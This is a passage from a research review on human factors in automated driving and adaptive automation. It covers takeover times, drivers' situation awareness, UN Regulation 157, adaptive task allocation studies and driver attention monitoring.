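| Visual task with hands free, rather than no task | +0.29 seconds | Significant |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds | Five studies or fewer |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no task | +1.19 seconds | Five studies or fewer |
| Other traffic rather than none | +0.49 seconds | Five studies or fewer |

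They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The baseline is an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a visual task, free hands and no other traffic to consider, for which the predicted average is 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20. With both, the average would be 3.25 seconds (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20), and the car would travel about 37 metres further than in the baseline case.

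Drivers tend to take longer to take back control when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver who has 15 seconds may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds when drivers had 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds available. The slower drivers were probably not less capable. Motivation could also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, if older drivers react more slowly but choose to take over promptly.

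Researchers disagree about whether heavier traffic slows takeovers. In Körber and colleagues' simulator experiment (2016), younger drivers without another task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds for these drivers. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, reports that takeover times fell by 10.8% with each step up in traffic volume. Heavy traffic may give drivers more to check but also make them more alert. Comparisons between studies are also prone to confounding, because experimenters who add traffic often make the event more urgent too. Körber's result is more convincing for the kind of emergency simulated, because the traffic varied within one experiment.

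The slowest drivers are the most likely to crash, and an average is a poor guide to how long they take. Suppose takeover times average 3.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, close to Körber's figures for heavy traffic. If they followed a bell curve, almost one driver in five would take longer than 4.6 seconds, the longest a driver can take and still stop after a seven-second warning. Very slow responses are more common in real takeovers than in a bell curve. When Omae and colleagues made the steering wheel of an automated car turn suddenly on a test track, the median response took about one second, but some drivers needed more than five, especially after an hour of driving.

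Published average response times leave out drivers who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody is in danger. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a safe amount of warning time.

Drivers on real roads can be faster. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. However, such reports come mainly from trained test drivers, whose job is to watch for trouble.

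### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

A fast takeover doesn't prove that the driver understood the scene. Liang and colleagues describe two moments that researchers have used as the start of manual driving. The first is physical readiness, such as when the hands return to the wheel. The second is the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. Physical readiness takes about the same time in very different situations, probably because it is largely a reflex. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure because they consider it a sign of conscious control. But a startled driver who jerks the wheel would also pass the two-degree threshold, even without understanding the scene.

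Lu, Coster and de Winter measured understanding more directly in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Placement improved little beyond 7 to 12 seconds, but speed judgements were still improving at 20. Participants only watched, so these times may not apply exactly to a real takeover, but they are several times longer than the 2.72 seconds drivers take to intervene. A driver therefore usually starts to steer or brake before fully understanding the traffic, and learns the rest while driving.

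Kusch and Frank found signs of this in a simulator experiment with 69 people, who took over after about half an hour of automated driving. Drivers who had been planning routes pressed the takeover button after 2.51 seconds on average, and drivers without a task after 2.41, which was not a meaningful difference. However, the route planners were less likely to remember the speed limit. The effect was weak, and a forgotten speed limit may not matter in an emergency, but it suggests that the route planners were less well informed even though they took over about as quickly. Planning routes also kept drivers less sleepy.

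Takeover quality is how safely the driver handles the car after intervening. One common measure is the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time left before a crash at any point, assuming nobody changes speed or direction. Kusch and Frank pooled nine simulator studies with 463 participants and found that non-driving tasks shortened this time by 1.09 seconds. The standardised effect was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.63, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to moderately large.

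Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments on Level 3 automation, covering both the timing and quality of takeovers. Non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, especially tasks that drew on the same resources as driving, such as vision. There was only weak evidence that having less time to take over impaired performance. Information shown to drivers during the takeover had no detectable effect, which weakens the case for using better displays to help them recover. Displays that drivers can study before a failure may work better, as such displays did for air traffic controllers.

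Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, found that what drivers do with their hands affects takeover time more than what they look at. Having to put something down lengthened takeovers by 0.63 standard deviations, and a visual task lengthened them by 0.33 compared with a non-visual one. If the standard deviation were 1.2 seconds, these delays would be about 0.75 and 0.4 seconds. Mounting a screen in the car could eliminate the first delay, but the screen would still take the driver's eyes off the road.

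Takeover time alone can be a poor guide to safety. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, collected 150 average takeover times from 36 papers. The mean was 2.6 seconds, and three-quarters of the averages fell between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. They sorted the 150 conditions into four groups, each made up of conditions with similar experimental designs. Two of the groups had almost the same average takeover time, 2.54 and 2.64 seconds, but their crash rates were 15.4% and 1.7%.

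Conditions in the group with the higher crash rate more often required drivers to do another task, which may explain the difference. The crash rates come from only ten conditions in one group and eight in the other. Only eight of the 36 papers reported crash data, and four of those reported no crashes.

Better estimates will be hard to get while researchers measure takeover quality in so many ways. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, argue that the lack of standard measures makes findings difficult to combine. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes, and some conflict. For example, a driver who brakes violently keeps a long time to collision, which counts as a good takeover by that measure, but may frighten the passengers or the driver behind.

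### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) provides the strongest evidence that looking at a hazard isn't enough to avoid it. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders to supervise were effective at keeping drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in the main result still hit the object while looking at it. Explicitly telling drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility did not prevent these crashes.

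Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, some drivers apparently assumed that it would deal with the object, and by the time they realised it wouldn't, it was too late to avoid the object. In Endsley's terms, this was a failure of comprehension rather than perception, and a camera would have classed these drivers as attentive.

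The percentage may not apply on ordinary roads. People on a test track may trust the researchers not to let them hit anything dangerous, and some drivers may have judged a rubbish bag safe to run over. But half an hour is a short time to build trust.

Other experiments suggest that expectation affects how drivers respond after they have looked at a hazard. Damböck and colleagues (2013) timed drivers from their first glance at a hazard to when they pressed the brake. When the vehicle ahead braked hard, this took 1.60 seconds under automation and 0.85 seconds in manual driving. When an animal ran into the road, it took 1.51 and 0.94 seconds. Drivers had already looked at the hazard when the timing began, so slow detection can't be the whole explanation. Some of the delay may have been the time needed to move a foot to the pedal. But in De Waard and colleagues' platoon experiment, half of the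 20 drivers never braked when a car cut in ten centimetres ahead of them, which suggests that they were leaving the problem to the automation.

Drivers' expectations can change after a single failure. In a simulator study by Young (2000), the automation failed, without an obvious warning, just as the car in front began to brake. Sixteen of 44 drivers responded the first time and 36 of 44 the second. By then they had learned that the car might not brake, though they had probably not become much better at seeing brake lights. This also casts doubt on the pooled takeover times, because in 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people took part in several conditions, often with repeated takeovers. The averages therefore partly describe drivers who were expecting another failure, and a driver facing a first failure would probably be slower.

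Where drivers look still matters. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, who classified drivers by how they divided their gaze between the road and a task. Drivers with the riskiest pattern crashed in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for those with the safest. Drivers usually have to be looking to notice a silent failure, but they must also be prepared for the car to be wrong. This limits how much Level 2 attention warnings can achieve if they respond only to gaze.

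### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have had to decide how long a Level 3 car must wait for its driver to take back control. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and in some cases change lanes, on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The text in force since January 2023 requires the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a standstill, but it must first wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request. It may start the manoeuvre immediately if the system or the vehicle has failed severely.

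These ten seconds don't guarantee that the hazard is at least ten seconds away. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. At a steady 120 km/h, it would cover 333 metres in ten seconds and another 139 while braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the manoeuvre should normally use. The request would therefore have to come about 470 metres before the exit. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, and the hazard may then be much closer. If a collision is imminent, the car itself has to brake or swerve.

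The regulation therefore depends less on the driver's awareness than Level 2 does. It still requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements within the last 30 seconds. The request to take over must include a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and it must become more insistent within four seconds. The car's own screens must stop showing anything unrelated to driving when the request starts, but the driver may still be holding a phone or a book.

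If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response, the system may switch off once it confirms that the driver is attentive. Looking at the road ahead or at the mirrors is enough to pass this test. Victor's drivers would have passed it too, although their situation was different because they had received no request to take over. A Level 3 request at least removes the false belief that the car will handle everything, but it gives no information about how fast the cars in the next lane are approaching.

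The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* lists Regulation 157 among the rules that regulators have amended or are amending to clarify how those rules interact with newer automated driving systems. In June, UN News (2026) reported the adoption of a broader regulation requiring such systems to drive at least as well as a competent human.

Ten seconds of warning is within the range of 5 to 15 seconds suggested by the experiments that Liang and colleagues list. The suggested time depends on the scenario and on what the researchers counted as success. Seven seconds is common in experiments, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers' awareness was still low with that much time. In a study by Wan and Wu (2018), the probability of a crash levelled off near zero once drivers had more than ten seconds. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may see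 no reason for the request and treat it as a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should adjust the time it allows for a takeover to the driver and the situation. It would predict how long the driver will take to intervene and add a buffer for understanding the scene and completing the manoeuvre. They calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6 seconds from published recommendations. The buffer is a rough guide at best. Most experimenters tested only two or three durations and recommended the longest, so someone who compared four and eight seconds, for example, could not have found that six was enough.

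Predicting whether a driver is ready to take back control is also difficult. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can show whether a driver is physically ready, and cameras can show where the driver is looking. Heart rate and similar signals might reveal more about the driver's mental state, but movement easily disturbs them. Even with all of these measures, the prediction could still be wrong for a driver who was looking straight ahead but expected the car to brake.

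## Why might automation that adapts keep people aware?

After a takeover request, a driver may have only seconds to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. Adaptive automation would act much earlier, changing what the driver does during the long stretches when nothing is wrong. Most experiments on the idea come from simulated cockpits, air traffic control and the supervision of unmanned military vehicles.

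The argument runs as follows:

1. Automation that never changes leaves people with little to do, so they stop checking it closely.
2. A short spell of doing the task themselves makes them look at the situation again, and some of what they learn stays with them after the automation resumes.
3. When demand rises, the automation can take the task back, so the manual work does not overload them.
4. A system can tell from the person, the task or the surroundings when to make each change.

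Experiments have tested whether people neglect automation that stays constant, whether a period of manual control helps, and whether extra assistance during busy periods improves performance. Fewer have measured what people knew about the situation. Very few have tested whether a system that responds to the person works better than one that makes the same changes at arbitrary times.

The evidence that people neglect constant automation is fairly strong. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collected several US Navy studies that used a desktop flight task. Participants kept a drifting target centred, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. Non-pilots caught more than 75% of engine malfunctions when they watched the gauges themselves. When automation monitored the gauges and they only had to catch what it missed, they caught about 32%.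 The decline was apparent after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots' detection rate fell from about 70% to 55%.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal of adaptive automation as keeping people's workload within a proper band, neither too high nor too low. The system adds automation to relieve an overloaded person and removes it to renew an idle person's awareness. Most experiments outside driving have tested adding automation, and their results do not necessarily apply to removing it.

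### What sets off a change

Researchers usually distinguish four triggers, which Morrison's report describes. Experimenters also often use a fixed schedule, though such a system is not really adapting.

| Trigger | Example in a car | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The car returns the steering two kilometres before roadworks | Ignores how busy or alert this driver is |
| Performance | The car takes the steering after the driver drifts out of lane twice | Responds only once performance has slipped |
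| Bodily signals | The car returns the steering when blinking and heart rate suggest drowsiness | Signals are noisy and differ between people |
| Model of the operator | The car returns the steering after 20 minutes, when a model predicts that attention will lapse | The prediction may be wrong for this driver |
| Fixed schedule | The car returns the steering for five minutes in every 30 | Ignores both the driver and the road |

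Performance is particularly hard to use as a trigger when the driver is only supervising. Steering gives a continuous record of how well the driver is doing, but a driver who is only watching may produce nothing to measure for an hour, until the car makes a mistake.

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, discusses hybrid triggers, which combine several kinds of evidence. A car might return steering to the driver only if they seem drowsy and the road is clear. Requiring both would prevent some badly timed handovers, but the car would also miss more of the moments when the driver needed one.

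The designer must also choose what to change. Morrison's report distinguishes between handing over a whole task, dividing it, and changing its form. A car could take over all the steering, correct the driver only near the edge of the lane, or replace a written reminder with a spoken one. The change has to relieve whatever is overloaded, so automatic steering does little for a driver who is struggling to follow a conversation.

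### One control loop, with numbers

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive automation as a loop in which the system monitors signals, uses them to estimate the person's state, and changes the automation when the estimate crosses a threshold.

A hypothetical car estimates its driver's workload from 0 to 100, averaged over the last ten seconds. The car always controls the speed, but either the car or the driver can steer. If the estimate falls below 30, the car announces a change and gives the driver the steering. If the estimate rises above 60, the car takes the steering back. The car waits at least three minutes between changes. Steering adds 20 points to this driver's workload.

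| Minute | Estimate | Who is steering | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | Car | Nothing, because the estimate is between the thresholds |
| 12 | 28 | Car | Gives the driver the steering |
| 12½ | 48 | Driver | Nothing |
| 14 | 64 | Driver | Waits, because only two minutes have passed |
| 15 | 66 | Driver | Takes the steering back |
| 15½ | 46 | Car | Nothing |

With a single threshold at 45, the car would give the driver the steering when the workload estimate was 28. Steering would raise the estimate to 48, so the car would take over again. The estimate would then return to 28 and the cycle would repeat. Two thresholds prevent this only if the gap between them is wider than the jump in workload that the change causes. Here the gap is 30 points and the jump is 20. If the upper threshold were 45 instead of 60, the steering would still go back and forth, and the waiting time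 would only limit it to one change every three minutes.

The waiting time also delays help, so this driver spends a minute above the upper threshold. A real car would need an exception for emergencies. Even then, a ten-second average would respond too slowly to a stopped vehicle five seconds ahead, so a loop like this can only prepare the driver for such an event.

A wrong workload estimate is the more serious problem. Suppose the car estimates workload partly from how quickly the driver responds to a small light, and treats slow responses as a sign of overload. A drowsy driver who is steering on an empty road has a true workload of 25 but responds slowly, so the car estimates it at 65. The car takes over the steering, leaving the driver with even less to do. The driver becomes drowsier and responds more slowly, which keeps the estimate high, so the car never returns control of the steering.

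Underestimating a driver's workload could be more dangerous than overestimating it. A driver concentrating on a lorry drifting towards their lane may sit very still with a steady pulse. If the car estimates their workload at 25 when it is actually 70, it hands them the steering when they are already busy and pushes their workload to 90.

Vogl and colleagues considered bodily signals too unreliable to control the adaptation in their experiment, so they calculated workload from a model of how much the flight tasks in each combination interfere with one another. This let them study what happens when control shifts between person and automation, but it didn't solve the problem of measuring a real person's state.

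### Giving a task back for ten minutes

The best-known evidence that manual control renews attention is in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants did three half-hour sessions of the flight task while automation monitored the engines. Some took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Others did so only if they had missed too many failures by then. A control group kept the automation throughout. All three groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both adaptive groups caught significantly more, even though the automation was monitoring the gauges again.

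In an early account of the experiment in Morrison's report, with 18 non-pilots, detection averaged about 35% before the manual spell and about 62% after it. The control group caught only about 30% in the first ten minutes after the spell. The benefit then faded over the remaining blocks. In a follow-up, participants took the gauges back twice, in spells that started half an hour apart, and detection was again higher afterwards. Experienced pilots also improved after a single manual spell.

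This simple change produced a large improvement, but that is not evidence that the system needs to respond to the person. Participants who took over the gauges at a set time did about as well as those who took over based on their own performance. The two groups may also have received almost the same treatment, because the average was 35% and most people would have fallen below the 57% threshold for getting the gauges back.

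The control group had no interruption, so the experiment can't separate the effect of manual control from that of a break in the routine. Finding malfunctions by hand for ten minutes also gave participants practice at the same skill the researchers tested next, and reminded them that engines fail. They may have caught more failures because they expected them, without knowing more about the aircraft as a whole. Steering for ten minutes on a clear motorway doesn't remind a driver that the car may fail to brake.

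Failures were also frequent enough in the experiment for the researchers to calculate a detection rate every ten minutes, and a car that failed that often could not be sold. It would also be hard to persuade buyers to accept the schedule, because ten minutes of manual control in every 30 would mean driving a third of a long motorway journey themselves. Morrison's report suggests adjusting the frequency of manual control to the level of performance required, so a lower standard would allow fewer interruptions.

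### Changing the amount of automation and its timing

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied how much the automation did and how long it was on. Participants did a control task that changed over time and a second task that required monitoring. Low, intermediate or high automation was on for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and participants worked manually for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

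The level of automation had the most influence on situation awareness and performance in the main task. Low-level automation gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave higher awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time with automation mainly affected how demanding the main task felt and how well people did the secondary task. People monitored better when automation was on for longer, because the main task took up less of their attention.

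Participants' awareness depended more on what they had to do while the automation was on than on whether they worked by hand for 40% or 80% of the time. This suggests that time in control was not the main influence on awareness. The benefits of automation level and timing also did not add up, since low-level automation did not perform best at the longest automation time. A designer therefore can't expect to find the best combination by choosing the level and timing separately.

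Kaber and Endsley's automation ran for fixed proportions of the time, regardless of how busy or attentive anyone was. Like the experiment on engine gauges, their experiment is better evidence about alternating between manual and automatic control than about automation that adapts to a person.

### Does responding to the person add anything?

An experimenter testing adaptation itself has to give two people the same automation for the same length of time, but match its timing to only one person's state. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment that did this using electrical activity in the brain. Students used a control to keep a target on track while doing a second task. For one group, automation came on when their brain signals indicated rising workload. Each person in a comparison group received automation at the same times as someone in the first group, regardless of their own workload.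 Another group received it at random.

The students whose own brain signals controlled the automation tracked the target better and rated their workload lower than either comparison group. This suggests that timing matters and that brain signals can help guide it. However, the automation helped people when they were busy and did not give idle people something to do. The study also reported results for tracking and workload, not awareness.

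Other experiments with bodily signals are less informative. In Wilson and Russell (2007), participants controlled four simulated drones while researchers recorded their brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. When these signals suggested high workload, the system slowed the targets down and made messages easier to reach. Performance improved by 50% compared with having no help, but slower targets would probably have helped at any time.

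A few experiments have compared awareness under adaptive and fixed automation, with mixed results. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2009 study in which Parasuraman and others had students supervise simulated drones and ground vehicles. When a student noticed too few changes on a map, the system began recognising targets automatically. Students noticed more changes with this adaptive help than with help that was always on, and found the work easier. Their answers to spoken questions showed better awareness with either kind of automation than with none, but no significant difference between the two.

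De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) found better awareness with automation that came on only when people had many vehicles to supervise. Calhoun and colleagues ran two drone experiments, in 2011 and 2012, in which automation helped more as participants' performance fell. Participants rated their own awareness higher with adaptive than with fixed automation in both experiments, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second. Self-ratings are weaker evidence of awareness than answers to questions about the scene.

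All of these systems added help when people were struggling. The students in the 2009 study may have become more aware than manual operators because automation freed their attention, much as it did for convoy drivers searching for roadside objects. This mechanism differs from renewing awareness through manual work.

### Surprise, switching and confusion

At every change of control, the person also has to notice the change, work out what they are now responsible for and resume a task that has continued without them. If the system makes the change because they are overloaded, they have to do this when they have the least attention to spare.

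Infrequent switching between manual and automatic control seems to do little harm. In one of the studies in Morrison's report, 24 non-pilots switched every ten minutes and performed no worse when a task came back to them than they had before it was automated. Faster switching may do more harm. In a later study, automation took over the tracking task for two minutes at a time. Participants switched three to ten times in 20 minutes, and performance got worse as the number of switches rose. The analysis was preliminary, and those who found the work hardest may have asked for help most often, so the switching may not have caused all the decline.

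O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2011 study by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues in which switching harmed performance when people were already busy, probably because it distracted them. This is a problem for systems that add help as workload rises. It favours switching before the busy period starts, which requires predicting accurately when that will be.

Laboratory tasks may also understate the effect of surprise. When the computer controlled the switching in the tracking study, participants saw a warning shortly before each change. A car could also give a warning, but a driver looking at a phone may not notice it.

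Confusion about who is in control could have worse consequences in a car than in most of these experiments. According to O'Hara and Higgins, people monitor mode changes poorly and often don't notice them, especially when a system has many modes. A participant who doesn't realise they have to monitor an engine gauge again may miss a simulated malfunction, whereas a car has nobody steering it if the driver doesn't realise they have to take over.

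Dividing a task between a person and automation can create confusion even when the mode doesn't change. When researchers in Morrison's programme divided the engine gauges between the participant and the automation, workload went up. For each signal, the participant first had to work out whose job it was to respond. A car that corrects the steering only some of the time could create the same uncertainty.

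People may also resent the loss of authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012, cited in O'Hara and Higgins) suggested that people will accept a machine that does what they can't do or have failed to do, but may object to one that stops them from doing what they want. A car that makes the driver take back the steering is a different case, because it withdraws a service the owner has paid for. Some owners would probably turn off the adaptive function.

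### Should the person or the system decide?

Adaptable automation avoids many of these problems, because people are not surprised by a switch they have just made, and they keep their authority.

*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies and found that awareness and trust tended to be higher when the person controlled the automation, while overall performance tended to be better when the system did. These are general impressions rather than pooled estimates. The studies define their terms inconsistently, and some treat control by the person as a type of adaptive automation. One of the studies, by Chen and colleagues (2017), found that neither approach could maximise performance while maintaining awareness.

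Leaving people in charge of the automation may matter more when they are under stress. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the automation. Systems that stepped in because performance had dropped sometimes made participants feel more tired and anxious, possibly because people who are already making mistakes take the intervention as criticism.

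Vogl and colleagues tested adaptive automation with 24 US Army aviators, who each did four ten-minute sessions of a flight task. The system chose a task to automate when estimated workload became too high, and a task to return to the pilot when it became too low. In half the sessions the system made the change itself, and in the other half it suggested the change and the pilot decided. The researchers also varied how much the display revealed about the system's reasoning. They measured awareness with the freeze method (SAGAT), scored from 0 to 1.

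Averaged over the two displays, comprehension was 0.84 when pilots could decline a change and 0.64 when they could not. Perception was slightly lower when they had the choice, at 0.56 compared with 0.64, and projection was about the same, at 0.45 and 0.47. Being able to decline a change therefore did not improve all three aspects of awareness.

The improvement in comprehension may also be narrower than it sounds, because one comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Pilots who had approved each change themselves would find that easier to remember. Drivers also need to know whether they or the car is steering, but knowing this isn't the same as understanding the traffic.

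Vogl and colleagues recommend suggestions that the pilot can decline and displays that reveal less about the automation. The evidence for the second recommendation is weaker. They write in their summary that the simpler display produced better projection, but in their table the average projection scores are 0.21 and 0.36 with the simpler display and 0.72 and 0.54 with the fuller one. The experiment had no condition with fixed automation, so it can't show whether either form of adaptation was better than none.

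The main argument for letting the system decide is that people who need a change may not ask for one. In a study by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in Morrison's report, participants could turn on automation to help manage fuel. Early in a 100-minute session, those with the largest errors used it most, but later, when participants were tired, those with large errors seldom used it. Asking for help also takes effort, as O'Hara and Higgins point out, and an overloaded person may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

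A suggestion from the car could alert a driver who has stopped paying attention to the road. But a drowsy driver can decline it, and a driver who often declines suggestions will soon do so without thinking.

One alternative is to let the system decide by default and give the person a veto. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* compared a hybrid of this kind with fixed, adaptive and adaptable automation in an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, and found that the hybrid improved performance. A veto takes effort only when the person disagrees, so it suits busy people better than a system that asks for permission each time. It helps less when the person hasn't noticed the change.

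### What a meta-analysis can say about awareness

No meta-analysis appears to have pooled the effect of adaptive automation on situation awareness by itself. Johnson comes closest, with a synthesis of 35 studies, published between 2000 and 2025, of industrial, military and similar work. The numbers in the table are in standard deviations, and positive ones mean a better result with adaptive automation, which for workload means a lower workload.

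| Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures, including awareness | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores for handling failures had a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.30 would be a gain of 6 points, with an interval from 1 to 11. But the estimate combines awareness with the detection of critical events and recovery from failures, so better recovery could produce the effect even if awareness did not change.

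Johnson also pooled changes made by the system with changes made by the person, so the estimates can't show which of the two should make them. The comparison conditions included manual work as well as fixed automation, and when the comparison is with manual work, any benefit of automation in general counts as a benefit of adapting it. The paper does not list the 35 studies, so readers can't check how many have this problem. It reports that triggers based on the person's state worked best and those based on performance worked least well, but gives no separate estimates.

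## Do attention monitoring and warnings keep drivers watching the road?

In the mildest form of adaptive automation, the car issues a reminder when the driver seems to have stopped paying attention, but its share of the driving stays the same. Most cars with partial automation (Level 2) already issue such reminders in some form. Drivers usually respond within a few seconds. There is much less evidence that they then keep watching the road, and the main field studies did not measure situation awareness.

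### From a sensor to a controlled stop

A driver monitoring system has to infer attention from behaviour. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A torque sensor in the steering wheel measures the turning force of a hand, a capacitive sensor detects touch, and a camera tracks the driver's head or eyes. Software then applies a rule to these readings, such as classing the driver as inattentive if they have not looked at the road for five seconds.

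Cameras differ in what they can detect. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft protocol from Europe's car safety rating programme, Euro NCAP, distinguishes between "owl" and "lizard" movements. Drivers making owl movements turn their head away from the road and their eyes follow, while those making lizard movements keep facing forward and move mainly their eyes, perhaps down to a phone. A system that tracks only the head could miss lizard movements.

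If the driver doesn't respond to a reminder, most systems escalate. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, Autopilot used only a torque sensor and had four stages:

1. A small picture of grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly.
2. Red hands, faster flashing and one short tone.
3. Two short tones.
4. A continuous tone, while the car slows down and locks the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the drive.

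Designers make the first warnings gentle to avoid annoying or startling the driver. They add sound because drivers who aren't looking at the screen will miss a visual warning. The slowdown and lockout are for drivers who ignore all the warnings, including those who deliberately misuse the system.

Not every car has all these stages. In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research organisation, compared three systems chosen for their different designs. Only Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise had a lockout. In *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, IIHS researchers Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021) recommended combining monitoring, escalating reminders and penalties for persistent inattention with other ways of keeping drivers involved. They warned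 that adopting only some of these measures could make disengagement more dangerous.

Some systems adapt more than the timing of the first reminder. Autopilot varied its escalation with the driver's behaviour and the road, and in three cases it went straight from the silent visual warning to the final stage. Euro NCAP's draft describes a "high sensitivity mode", in which a car gives collision warnings and other assistance earlier once it has classed its driver as impaired. Mueller and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test, that cars could escalate faster for drivers who have already needed many reminders on the same trip.

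### Missed detections and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can give many unnecessary reminders, because drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose a driver is inattentive in 36 of the 360 ten-second stretches in an hour's drive. A monitor that detects 90% of the inattentive stretches catches about 32. If it also misclassifies 10% of the other 324 stretches, it gives about 32 more reminders to an attentive driver, so half of its reminders are false alarms. The designer could reduce false alarms by making the car wait longer before each reminder, but the car would then react later to real lapses and miss the short ones.

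The false alarm rate in Mueller and colleagues' study was similar to the one in this example. In about half of the cases where Autopilot gave only a first-stage reminder, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The sensor needed a turning force, which a resting hand doesn't always supply. Even in eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the warnings began. The system was wrong about the drivers' hands in these cases, but not necessarily about their attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message.

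Unnecessary warnings can make drivers less willing to respond to necessary ones. In *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues (2022) cite studies in which drivers completely ignored warnings from assistance systems or found them annoying enough to affect their driving.

Camera footage also doesn't always show where a driver is looking. Mueller and colleagues could not code drivers' gaze in about a third of the first-stage reminders, partly because of dark sunglasses and night driving. They used ordinary video, so a camera built for eye tracking may do better.

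Even a perfect eye tracker would fail to detect a driver who is looking at the road without understanding it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) acknowledges in the introduction to its rules for Level 2 systems, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), that monitoring systems cannot currently assess "cognitive disengagement" directly. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, some drivers hit an object while looking at it, and a reminder based on gaze would not have helped them.

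### What experiments have tested

In 2014, de Winter and colleagues judged adaptive approaches feasible because researchers had "successfully tested" a monitor that gave drivers feedback when they took up a non-driving task. They cited Flemisch and colleagues (2011), Salinger (2012) and Merat and colleagues (2014). This is weak support for attention reminders, because the review covers all three in one sentence and gives no figures for gaze, awareness or crashes. The simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues also tested more than prompts, since the car returned control to drivers who looked away for too long.

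Much more research has examined the design of the warnings. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 96 papers, published between 2011 and 2021, on how cars with at least Level 1 automation alert their drivers. They concluded that alerts combining several senses, such as a light with a sound or vibration, are effective. They also compiled existing advice to use sound to get the driver's attention and a display to explain the problem. But the review concentrated on requests to take back control, which give the driver a specific task. A driver who responds well to such a request may not keep watching an uneventful road after a reminder.

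The experiments by Victor and colleagues are more informative about supervision, because they measured both drivers' attention and whether they crashed. Reminders kept drivers watching the road but did not prevent the crashes. This supports using reminders to keep drivers from looking away, but not to keep them from trusting the car too much.

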